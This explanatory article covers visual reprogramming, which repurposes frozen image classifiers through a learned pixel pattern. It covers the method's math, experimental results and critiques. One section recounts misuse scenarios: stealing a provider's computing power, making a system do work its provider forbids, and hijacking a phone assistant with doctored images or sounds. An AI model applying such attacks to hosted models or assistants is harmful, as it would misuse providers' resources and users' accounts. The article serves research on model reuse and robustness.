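# Visual reprogramming: repurposing a fixed image classifier with one learned input pattern

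## What visual reprogramming is

Visual reprogramming makes a trained image classifier perform a task it wasn't trained for, without changing the classifier. The user trains a single pattern of pixel values, adds it to every image of the new task, and interprets the classifier's usual output as an answer to that task. For example, a network trained to classify photographs of dog breeds and vehicles can be made to classify handwritten digits. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018), from Google Brain, introduced the method as a kind of attack. Most work since then treats it as a way to reuse an existing model without paying to train a new one.

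The classifier is called the frozen model because its weights never change. The source task is the one it originally learned, and the target task is the one it performs with the pattern's help. In most of the experiments, the source task is classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Pixels, logits and gradients

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, sums the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class the network was trained to distinguish. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides it by the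 sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. This is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each adjustable quantity, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity rose slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working back through the layers from the output. Training then moves each quantity a small step against its gradient entry, and repeats.

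In ordinary training the adjustable quantities are the weights, and the images stay as they are. But the loss depends on the pixels too. With the weights held still, backpropagation can carry on past the first layer and produce a gradient with respect to the input, with one entry per pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this gradient to break a classifier. They shifted every pixel value of a photograph by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, so that the loss went up:

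x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The change was too small for a person to notice, but it altered the label that the classifier assigned. Visual reprogramming also uses the input gradient, but instead to lower the loss on a new task. The same change to the pixels has to work for every image.

### Three parts and one objective

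The method consists of an input transformation, the frozen model and a label mapping, applied in that order. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, write the training objective in a form that covers nearly all the variants:

minimise over θ and ω: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f_out( f_P( f_in(xᵢ | θ) ) | ω ), yᵢ )

The n target images xᵢ have labels yᵢ. The input transformation f_in turns a target image into something the frozen model f_P accepts, and θ now stands for the values of the pattern, not the model's weights. The label mapping f_out turns the scores for source classes into a target label, and ω stands for its parameters, if it has any. The loss ℓ compares the result with the correct label. The weights of f_P do not appear under "minimise" because they stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the target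 task.

Visual reprogramming needs a label mapping because an ImageNet classifier has no output for "seven" or "tumour". *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) gives the example of diagnosing autism from brain-connectivity data, where the ImageNet classes tench, goldfish and hammerhead could together stand for "autism" and another group of classes for "not autism". The probability of a target class is then the average of the probabilities of the source classes assigned to it. The pairing can be arbitrary, as it was in the earliest work, because the input pattern is trained to produce the right answers under that pairing. Later methods choose the pairing from data or learn a fuller mapping.

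Chen places few conditions on the source and target tasks. The target images must have no more dimensions than the model's input, and there must be no more target classes than source classes. The tasks don't have to be similar.

### The padded form

Elsayed and colleagues put a small target image in the middle of a large input and let the pattern fill the space around it:

X_adv = X + tanh(W ⊙ M)

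X is the full-size input array, with the target image at its centre and zeros elsewhere. W is an array of the same size that holds the numbers training adjusts. M is the mask, with zeros where the target image sits and ones everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so M sets to zero every part of W that would fall on the image. The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, the range to which the networks' ordinary input images had been rescaled, and keeps zero at zero. The pattern is tanh(W ⊙ M), and X_adv is the image that goes into the classifier.

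The objective in the 2018 work is the general one above with a penalty added:

minimise over W: −log P(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

Here h(y) is the source class, or set of source classes, that stands for the target label y, and P is the probability the frozen model assigns to it. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 or 0.05 in those experiments). It discourages large values, and Elsayed and colleagues included it to reduce overfitting.

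Because the pattern is added to the input, its gradient follows directly from the input gradient. For each training image, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to X_adv. Multiplying this gradient by the mask and by the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(W ⊙ M), averaging over the images, and adding the penalty's contribution gives the update for W. After training, the user needs no more gradients and runs the new task by adding a stored array to each image and looking up which target label the predicted source class stands for.

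Adding the same pattern to every input could not do this much with a linear model. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values, so the pattern adds the same amount to that logit for every image. This could favour one class over another, but it could not change how the classifier weights the image's own pixels. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming must rely on nonlinear interactions between pattern and image inside the network.

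### Padding, watermarking and the number of trainable values

Two layouts are common. Padding shrinks the image and puts the pattern in a border around it, which lowers the image's resolution. Watermarking resizes the image to fill the whole input and lays the pattern over all of it or over a region that the mask selects. This keeps the resolution but disturbs the picture. Cai and colleagues suspect that the disturbance hurt a small network on a dataset of textures, where padding did relatively well.

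Padding experiments also differ in the size of the target image. Older ones pasted it in at its original size, so a 32 × 32 picture covered about 2% of a 224 × 224 input. Newer ones first resize it, usually to 192 × 192. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) ran both versions through the same ImageNet network. They trained no pattern and fitted only a mapping from the network's logits to the target classes. Average accuracy over twelve datasets was 54.7% with the original sizes and 68.6% with resizing. Results from two papers that both report "padding" can therefore differ by about 14 percentage points because of resizing alone.

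With a 192 × 192 image inside a 224 × 224 input, the border is 16 pixels wide on each side. The whole input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, the image takes up 192 × 192 × 3 = 110,592 of them, and the border has the remaining 39,936. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, give the number of values in a frame of width p as 2Cp(H + W − 2p), for an input with C colour channels, height H and width W (here a number, not the array above). For p = 16 this is also 39,936. Their preferred design was a frame 30 pixels wide. They also call it padding, but they lay it over the edges of a full-size image, so in the sense used here it is a watermark.

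| What training adjusts | Number of values |
|---|---|
| 16-pixel border around a 192 × 192 image | 39,936 |
| 30-pixel frame laid over a 224 × 224 image | 69,840 |
| Pattern over the whole 224 × 224 image | 150,528 |
| All weights of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network | about 25 million |
| All weights of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer | about 86 million |

The 16-pixel border thus has about 0.16% as many trainable values as ResNet-50 has weights, which saves storage when one model serves many tasks. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's internal features, can need even fewer values. ViT-Base represents an image by 768 features, so a probe for ten classes needs only 7,690 values, under a fifth of the border's count.

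A small parameter count also doesn't make training fast, because at every step the gradient has to travel back through the entire frozen network to reach the pixels. Li and colleagues note that recent methods commonly train for hundreds of passes over the data, and Bahng and colleagues used 1,000. Unlike a probe, a pattern sits entirely outside the model, so once someone has learned it, a user who can only submit images can apply it.

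### What the pattern is not

The altered photograph in the 2014 work is an adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, to cause a mistake. Each image needs its own computed change. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single small change can cause mistakes on most images. They computed it from 10,000 training images and let it alter each pixel value by at most 10, when the largest value in an image is typically about 250. Added to photographs not used in the computation, it changed the predicted label for between 78% and 94% of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

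A reprogramming pattern is likewise one array for all images, but causing errors is a much less demanding goal than performing a task. Any wrong label counts as an error, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations mostly pushed images towards a few dominant labels. A reprogrammed classifier has to give different answers to different images, and those answers have to be correct. However, the pattern need not be small or hard to see, and whoever trains it does not need to work out the desired output for each future image, as an attacker who aims at a particular wrong label does.

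Prompt tokens are easier to confuse with a pattern because they too are learned, shared across images and used with frozen weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token, before its main layers process them. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) inserts extra learned vectors among these tokens, either before the first layer only or before every layer, and trains a new linear output layer along with them. Fifty such tokens at the first layer of ViT-Base contain 38,400 values, almost as many as the 16-pixel border. But tokens go inside the network, so using them requires internal access and a particular architecture, whereas a pixel pattern works with any network that takes an image.

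### One method, several names

Elsayed and colleagues chose the name "adversarial reprogramming" because they were concerned about misuse. For example, they worried that somebody might turn the classifier behind a cloud photo service into a free solver of captchas, the image puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts. "Model reprogramming" came into use as researchers stopped presenting the method as an attack and applied it to speech and language models as well as images. Chen traces this history. Bahng and colleagues adapted the term "visual prompting" from language models, where a prompt is text that steers a frozen model towards a task. They used "visual prompt" for any change to the pixels that adapts a model, and acknowledged that adversarial reprogramming does the same thing under a different name.

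The names have since become inconsistent. Li and colleagues follow a recent convention in which "VP", for visual prompting, means a watermarking baseline and "AR", for adversarial reprogramming, means a padding one, so two names for the same method now refer to two layouts of it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, complain that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably, and propose keeping the first for pixels and the second for tokens. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, found that "model reprogramming" sometimes also refers to changes in a network's internal embeddings. It is safest to check a paper's formula for the input to see which method it used.

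### Two kinds of overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training examples better than it fits new examples from the same distribution. Visual reprogramming involves two sets of training examples, and overfitting can happen on either.

The pattern can overfit because it has tens of thousands of adjustable values, while some target datasets have only a few thousand images. When Cai and colleagues laid a shared pattern over the inputs of a vision transformer, training accuracy approached 100% on some tasks while test accuracy stayed low. They also enlarged a small auxiliary network that shapes the mask for each image. As it grew from about 7,000 parameters to 6.2 million, training accuracy on a satellite-image task rose steadily from 94.9% to 98.1%, but test accuracy peaked at 93.5% and then fell to 93.2%. Li and colleagues similarly report that training loss keeps falling while accuracy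 on held-out images does not improve. The λ penalty in the 2018 objective guards against this kind of overfitting.

The frozen model can also have overfitted its own source data. Comparing its accuracy on its training images with its accuracy on new images from the source task shows whether it did. This kind of overfitting matters for privacy because a model that behaves differently on its training examples may let an outsider work out whether a given picture was among them, an attack called membership inference. Training a pattern neither causes nor fixes this overfitting, because the model's weights don't change. A pattern can generalise well to new target images even when the frozen model is badly overfitted, or merely memorise its few thousand training examples when the model is well trained.

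## Making ImageNet classifiers count squares and read digits

Elsayed and colleagues tried the padded form of the method on six networks that others had trained on ImageNet and released. Three belonged to the Inception family, and three were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. All six are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and use the same weights at every position. The researchers repurposed each network for three new tasks: counting squares, reading handwritten digits and sorting small colour photographs. They learned a separate pattern for each pairing of network and task, eighteen in all.

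### Three tasks and their scores

Elsayed and colleagues started with a simple counting task. They generated pictures of 36 × 36 pixels, each containing one to ten white squares with black frames. Each square was 9 pixels wide and placed at random on a 4 × 4 grid. The picture covered about 1.4% of a 299 × 299 input, which left 264,315 trainable values for the pattern around it.

Elsayed and colleagues needed ten ImageNet classes to represent the ten possible answers, and they used the first ten in the list. These run from tench, goldfish and great white shark to ostrich (ML Platform, 2018). The correct output was therefore "tench" for a picture with one square and "ostrich" for a picture with ten. The classes have nothing to do with the numbers, but this doesn't matter because training fits the pattern to the pairing.

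Elsayed and colleagues tested the networks on 100,000 randomly sampled pictures. Inception V3 counted the squares correctly in 99.93% of them.

For the digits they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels. The same ten ImageNet classes now stood for the ten digits. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 colour images fall into ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. These are the accuracies in percent, on test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, beside each network's accuracy on its original task:

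| Network | ImageNet | Counting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |

A better ImageNet classifier was not always easier to repurpose. Inception V4 and Inception-ResNet V2 beat Inception V3 by more than two points on ImageNet, but scored lower than it on both digits and photographs. Elsayed and colleagues report one result for each network and task, with no repeated runs, so I wouldn't read much into one-point differences. The difference between families is clearer, since all three Inception networks beat all three ResNets on CIFAR-10. The ResNet patterns also tend to share a coarse, slowly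 varying texture, whatever the task, and the Inception patterns don't resemble them. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that how a pattern works depends partly on the architecture.

The 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, achieved with only a frame of pixels, is far above the 10% expected by chance. It was also about what people then expected from a fully connected network, a simpler design without sliding filters, trained from scratch. Li and colleagues have since reported 86.2% for a ResNet-18 and 95.3% for a larger ResNeXt-101, leaving the pattern untrained and fitting a better mapping to the outputs. They enlarged the images first, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because the same ResNet-18 gets only 63.0% with enlarged images, a trained pattern and a random assignment of classes.

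### Did the pattern memorise its examples?

The MNIST pattern for Inception V3 has 265,851 adjustable values, more than four for every training image. With that many values, overfitting is a serious risk, so Elsayed and colleagues measured accuracy on both the training and test images.

On MNIST, Inception V3 scored 97.81% on the training images and 97.53% on the test images. For three of the six networks, the test score was slightly higher than the training score, which memorising the training images would not explain.

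On CIFAR-10, the pattern worked less well on new images than on its training images. Inception V3 scored 73.11% on the training photographs and 69.11% on the test photographs. This four-point gap was the widest among the six classifiers, and the others ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 points. So the pattern picked up something specific to its training images, but most of the improvement carried over. Compared with the 10% expected by chance, accuracy was 63.1 points higher on the training photographs and 59.1 points higher on new ones, so about 94% of the gain remained.

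The 73% training accuracy matters more than the four-point drop from overfitting. Going by the settings that Elsayed and colleagues list, training went through the CIFAR-10 training set about 1,800 times, yet the network still misclassified 27% of those images. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether no better pattern existed or their training procedure had failed to find one.

The counting result doesn't allow the same check. Sixteen grid positions and one to ten squares give only 58,650 different pictures, and the training run for Inception V3 processed 20 million. Most of the 100,000 evaluation pictures had probably appeared in training. The 99.9% score shows that a frame can make the network produce the right outputs for the ten counts, but it is weak evidence that the frame would work on new inputs.

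Theory offers little reassurance at this scale. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, worked out how many target examples are enough to guarantee that a learned pattern does nearly as well on new data as the best pattern available. They assumed a model that reveals only its predicted class, and a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the sufficient number is

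n ≈ ( p(L + 1) + d ) / ε²

where p is the number of values in the pattern, L the number of hidden layers, d a measure of how flexible the label mapping is, and ε the tolerated shortfall in accuracy. A fixed assignment of ten classes has d = 0, so everything depends on the size of the pattern and the depth of the network. With p at 265,851 and only 60,000 images, the guarantee is empty. The gap on MNIST was 0.3 points all the same. The bound has to hold for every conceivable target task, including ones with random labels, and handwritten digits are a much friendlier case.

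The worry behind the bound is still reasonable, because many target datasets are much smaller than MNIST. *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation* (2025) reports strong overfitting in patterns that cover the whole image. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard remedy, raised accuracy on a flower dataset by 12 points. Overfitting is also a privacy risk. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), Wu, Wen and colleagues could tell with up to 93% accuracy whether a given image had been used to train a pattern, and they succeeded more often when the pattern had overfitted more.

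### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

A pattern can only add a constant to a linear model's scores, and Elsayed and colleagues use a short formula to show it. Write the input as the target image x̃ followed by the pattern θ, and split the weights v into those that multiply the image and those that multiply the pattern. Then

v · x = v_image · x̃ + v_pattern · θ

The last term doesn't contain the image, so it is the same for every input.

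Small numbers make the consequence easier to see. Suppose that the image is a single pixel with brightness x, and that the frame has two pixels with values p and q, which training may choose. The frozen model answers A if its score is positive and B if it is negative:

score = 2(x + p) − x + q − ½

This expands to x − ½ + (2p + q). Without a pattern, p and q are zero, so a dark image with x = 0 scores −½ and gets the answer B, while a lighter image with x = 1 scores ½ and gets A.

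Now suppose the new task needs the opposite answers. The dark image gets A only if 2p + q is greater than ½, and the light image gets B only if 2p + q is less than −½. No pattern can meet both conditions, because the light image scores exactly one point more than the dark one whatever p and q are.

Next, pass the bracket through a ReLU unit:

score = 2 · max(0, x + p) − x + q − ½

Without a pattern, this model behaves just like the linear one, since x is never negative. With p = −1 and q = 1, both answers flip. For the dark image, the unit receives −1 and outputs 0, so the score is 0 − 0 + 1 − ½ = ½ and the answer is A. For the light image, the unit receives 0 and again outputs 0, so the score is 0 − 1 + 1 − ½ = −½ and the answer is B. Here p reverses the effect of brightness by switching the unit off. While the unit is on, it contributes 2x, which outweighs the −x elsewhere in the formula,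 so a brighter image scores higher. With the unit off, only the −x remains, so a brighter image scores lower. Then q shifts the two scores to either side of zero.

Swapping the names of A and B in the label mapping would not be enough for the linear model to match this behavior. For an image with x = 2 under the same pattern, the unit receives 1 and switches back on, so the score is 2 − 2 + 1 − ½ = ½, which means A.

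| Brightness x | Linear model, with c = 2p + q | ReLU model, no pattern | ReLU model, p = −1 and q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − ½ | −½ (B) | ½ (A) |
| 1 | c + ½ | ½ (A) | −½ (B) |
| 2 | c + 1½ | 1½ (A) | ½ (A) |

The linear model's score rises steadily with brightness, so it changes sign at most once. The model therefore can't answer A, B, A for the three images under any pattern, and swapping the names doesn't help.

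The first layer of a real network is linear until its nonlinear function is applied, so the pattern can only add a constant to each unit's input there. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this amounts to changing the first layer's biases, the adjustable constants that networks already have. In a convolutional network, the pattern allows somewhat more freedom than the biases do, because its contribution can vary across the picture while each bias is the same at every position. Everything the pattern achieves depends on which units these constants switch on and off, and on how the later layers respond.

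In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), Englert and Lazić constructed a reprogramming pattern for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights. They sorted the units into those that helped with a given two-class task and those that hurt, then solved for a pattern that left the helpful units alone and lowered the input to each unhelpful one by a fixed amount. For large enough inputs and tasks that are not too difficult, the expected accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 100%. The method requires a hidden layer no wider than the input, since otherwise there may be no pattern that shifts every unit's input as required.

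Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a network with fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region by adjusting only its biases, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. The proof requires enormous widths, but in experiments a network with 32,000 hidden units and one set of random weights learned seven image tasks, using different biases for each. On most of them it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size. A pixel pattern, however, can produce only some of the possible combinations of biases, because ImageNet networks generally have more units in their first layer than there are values in the input.

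### What the controls rule out

What a pattern relies on in the frozen network can't be inferred from the scores alone. Elsayed and colleagues tried three variations. They changed the target images in one, changed how the network had been trained in another, and used an untrained network in the third.

Inception V3 can be reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits with 97.1% accuracy even when their pixels are shuffled, compared with 97.5% when they are intact. Elsayed and colleagues reported this test in the 2019 version of their paper. In the first version, they had suggested that the new tasks might share enough structure with ImageNet for the pattern to benefit. Digits might share some because pen strokes look like the edges and curves in photographs, but shuffling scatters the strokes into dots. The shuffle has to be the same for every image, because otherwise the digits could be classified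 only by their overall mix of light and dark.

This shows that the target images don't have to look like photographs, or even have strokes and shapes. I think it is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because the ten digits are still fairly easy to tell apart from individual pixel values after a shuffle. Shuffling destroys much more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

The next control tested adversarial training, one of the most common defences at the time, which mixes adversarial examples into each batch of training images so that the network learns to classify them correctly. If reprogramming exploited the same weakness as adversarial examples, a network trained this way should have resisted it. But a reprogrammed Inception V3 with adversarial training reached 97.52% on MNIST, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary one.

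Elsayed and colleagues offer two reasons why adversarial training failed to prevent reprogramming. Reprogramming aims to repurpose the network rather than force a particular mistake, and the pattern can be large, whereas the attacks that adversarial training guards against change each pixel only slightly. The second reason seems stronger to me, because a network can learn to ignore small changes and still respond to a border of intense colours that covers 99% of its input. The test covered only MNIST and one kind of adversarial training, so it leaves open whether another form might work.

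The last control replaced the trained weights with random ones to test whether the architecture was enough by itself. The untrained networks mostly did worse than the trained ones. Inception V3 reached 45.4% on MNIST, and four other networks reached between 10.3% and 18.6%, the lowest of which was at chance. Their accuracy on the training images was just as low, so the patterns had failed to fit the task at all rather than overfitted.

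The exception is ResNet V2 50, which reached 93.3% with random weights, less than two points below its trained counterpart. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a pattern repurposes features the network has already learned, but this network hardly needed those features. The shuffled digits also fit that conclusion poorly, since it's hard to see how edge and texture detectors learned from photographs would help with a scatter of dots. Elsayed and colleagues did mention that random networks might do badly for simpler reasons, such as poorly scaled weights. Englert and Lazić later supported this explanation by getting between 72% and 92% on MNIST from six untrained networks, after giving their normalisation layers sensible starting values.

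### The misuse they feared and the flexibility they saw

Anyone who looked at the input would notice a frame of coloured noise around a tiny digit. For the 2019 version, Elsayed and colleagues therefore tried patterns that cover fewer pixels and patterns whose values stay close to zero. Both kinds still worked, but with lower accuracy. The team also hid the small image and the pattern together inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph, and Englert and Lazić count that attempt as a success too.

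The most direct misuse they considered was the theft of computing power. A trained pattern costs almost nothing to use, and whoever runs the network pays for the computation. They thought it would be worse if someone made a provider's system do work that violates the provider's code of ethics. They also worried that an attacker could use a doctored image or sound file to take over a phone assistant, which can read a person's email and calendar and use their credit cards.

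Their experiments only partly support the first of these worries. They assumed an attacker who has the network's weights and could therefore run it without stealing anything. Such an attacker would have a reason to steal computing only if they learned the pattern on a copy and then used it on a service that hosts the same network. (Later researchers learned patterns by querying a model they couldn't see inside.) The tasks also gave an attacker little reason to steal. Training the digit pattern for Inception V3 meant sending 24 million images forwards and backwards through a large network, and training a small digit classifier takes far less computing. Theft is worthwhile only if the attacker couldn't easily learn to do the new task in some other way.

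Elsayed and colleagues were as interested in the good uses of reprogramming as in the harmful ones. People usually adapt a trained network by training a new output layer, as in a linear probe. They had shown that changing the input could work instead, and they saw this as a new form of transfer learning, in which many tasks could share one large network and the cost of running it.

Elsayed and colleagues also speculated about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward between steps. Some of these can in principle carry out any computation. If an attacker found inputs that made such a network do a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and shifting its attention when the counter reaches zero, the attacker could chain these operations into arbitrary programs. Elsayed and colleagues mention mining cryptocurrency as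 one use for the stolen computing power. They tested none of this, and all their experiments were on images.

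## Networks that resist reprogramming

Every trained network in the 2018 experiments had learned ImageNet, and a pattern repurposed all of them. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe a failure in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. They tried to make a small convolutional network trained on handwritten Chinese digits read the Arabic digits of MNIST. They expected this to be easier than repurposing a classifier of photographs, because both tasks involve telling ten handwritten numerals apart. The reprogrammed network got 19.1% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, got 90.1% with the same procedure.

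The same architecture can be easy or hard to reprogram, depending on what it was first trained on. When Zheng and colleagues trained AlexNet on the Chinese digits instead of ImageNet, reprogramming it for MNIST gave only 21.8% accuracy. So although the small network has only four convolutional layers, its size isn't the main reason it resists reprogramming.

In each test the pattern formed a frame around the target image, and the pattern's values lay between −1 and 1. Training made 100 passes over 5,000 target images, and the accuracies come from 1,000 new ones. The first ten source classes stood for the ten target classes, in order.

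### The best pattern to a first approximation

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by asking how much any single pattern could lower the loss. Write δ for the pattern and gᵢ for the input gradient of target image i, with zeros wherever the mask forbids changes. For a small pattern, the loss on image i changes by about δ · gᵢ, the sum of each pattern value times its gradient entry. Averaging over all n images gives

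L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g, where g = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ

The product δ · g is a sum with one term, δⱼgⱼ, for each pixel value j. The terms don't affect one another, so each δⱼ can take its own best value between −1 and 1. If gⱼ is positive, the best choice is −1, which contributes −gⱼ. If gⱼ is negative, the best choice is +1, which contributes gⱼ, also a negative number. Either way the contribution is −|gⱼ|. The best pattern is therefore −sign(g), and the predicted fall in the loss is

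‖g‖₁ = Σⱼ |gⱼ|

which is called the ℓ1 norm of g. This is the 2014 recipe for adversarial examples with the sign reversed and the gradient averaged over many images.

By this account, reprogramming should work better when the pattern covers more pixels, since the sum then has more terms. It should also work better when the gradients of different images agree, since otherwise they cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement with a ratio they call gradient alignment:

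r = ‖g‖₁ / ( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₁ )

The denominator is how much the loss would fall if every image could have its own pattern, which is ‖gᵢ‖₁ for image i. So r is the fraction of that reduction that remains when all the images share one pattern.

For example, suppose the gradients for two images with respect to a pattern of three values are (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.4, −0.1). The absolute values add up to 0.6 for each image, so separate patterns would lower the loss by 0.6 on average. The average gradient is (0.2, −0.3, 0), and its ℓ1 norm is 0.5. The best shared pattern sets the first value to −1 and the second to +1. The third value makes no difference because its gradients cancel. Alignment is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

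For r to be 1, no two gradients can have opposite signs at any pixel value. Zheng and colleagues remark that r reaches 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero, but this is not always true. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their average, (1, 0), has norm 1 while each has norm 2, so r is 0.5. In the paper's example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), r is 1 because the two gradients are never non-zero in the same place.

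Given the correction, values of r are comparable only when they cover the same number of images. If the gradients' entries are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, r is about 1/√n for n images, however many pixels there are, or 14% for 50 images and 1.4% for 5,000. Such gradients therefore mostly cancel, even in large input spaces, where Zheng and colleagues suggest that alignment should be high because independent random gradients are nearly orthogonal.

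### Alignment across fourteen tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested the account on fourteen combinations of network, source task and target task. They used three architectures: the small network (CWNet), AlexNet and the more recent EfficientNet. They computed r at the start of training the pattern and again at the end. These are ten of the fourteen results, in percent:

| Source → target | Network | Accuracy without pattern | Accuracy with pattern | r at start | r at end |
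|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 5.3 | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet → Chinese digits | AlexNet | 2.5 | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | EfficientNet | 14.3 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | AlexNet | 11.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.3 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| MNIST → Chinese digits | AlexNet | 12.8 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
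| MNIST → Chinese digits | CWNet | 9.5 | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese digits → MNIST | AlexNet | 9.9 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits → MNIST | CWNet | 9.9 | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| Untrained → MNIST | AlexNet | 11.8 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Similarity between the tasks did not help. Without a pattern, a network trained on Chinese digits classified Arabic digits no better than one trained on photographs, and with a pattern it did much worse than the photograph network. Before the pattern was trained, the networks tended to assign nearly all the padded images to one or a few classes, probably because most of each image was the same blank border. Zheng and colleagues considered using these predictions to choose a better label mapping, but estimated that this could help with at most three of the ten classes.

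Mask size had a modest effect. The experiments used square masks 64, 128 and 224 pixels wide on the four ImageNet cases where reprogramming worked. The largest mask has about twelve times the area of the smallest, and its accuracy was between 8 and 20 points higher. Under the first-order account, the loss reduction is proportional to the number of pixels, so the gain might have been larger, but the smallest masks already scored between 70.6% and 89.9%.

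Across the fourteen tasks, alignment at the end of training correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Alignment at the start had no significant correlation with accuracy. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to two outliers, the networks trained on Chinese digits, which started with alignment above 92% and then failed. Without them, the correlation between starting alignment and accuracy is above 0.8. But these outliers are the surprising failures the account was meant to explain, and a user who checked alignment beforehand would have picked them as the most promising networks.

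Englert and Lazić object that the 0.98 is unsurprising and doesn't help predict success. A user can measure the final alignment only once the pattern exists, and by then can simply test the pattern's accuracy on new images.

Successful reprogramming may also cause the alignment. When a pattern classifies 98% of the images correctly and confidently, the losses and gradients for those images are close to zero, so the few remaining mistakes dominate the average. If only 20 of 1,000 images had sizeable gradients, and these pointed in random directions, r would be about 1/√20, or 22%. If all 1,000 did, r would be about 3%. The values in the table span a similar range, from 4.8% for the worst trained network to 21.1% for the best.

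The relation between alignment and accuracy also weakens when the mask changes. With the smallest mask, AlexNet got 76.5% on MNIST at an alignment of 7.2%. With the full-sized mask, the small network got only 45.3% on Chinese digits at an alignment of 13.6%.

### A falling loss is not a working classifier

Zheng and colleagues point out that their approximation can hold even for large patterns if the classifier is linear or nearly so. But a linear classifier can't be reprogrammed, because the pattern only adds the same amount to a given score whatever the image. Their account is therefore most reliable where the method cannot work. The two claims are compatible because the approximation concerns the loss, while the limit on reprogramming concerns the ability to tell images apart.

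Suppose that a linear model chooses between answers A and B, and that half the target images are labelled A. Without a pattern, it gives A a probability of 0.98 for every image. Let v be the weights on the pattern's pixels. The loss gradient is 0.98v for an image labelled B and −0.02v for an image labelled A. The average gradient is 0.48v and the average gradient norm is 0.5 times the norm of v, so r is 0.96. The first-order account predicts a large fall in the loss, and a pattern achieves this by lowering the score for A on every image until its probability is 0.5. The average loss drops from 1.97 to 0.69, but accuracy stays at 50%. The gradients are now 0.5v and −0.5v, so they cancel and r is zero.

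Both failed networks initially put almost all the digits into very few classes, and their gradient alignment fell from above 92% to near 5%. The gradients were probably aligned at first because nearly every image needed the same correction, away from the dominant class. Once the pattern had made that correction, different images needed different changes, so their gradients mostly cancelled when averaged. High initial alignment can therefore reflect nothing more than a classifier's strong bias toward a few classes.

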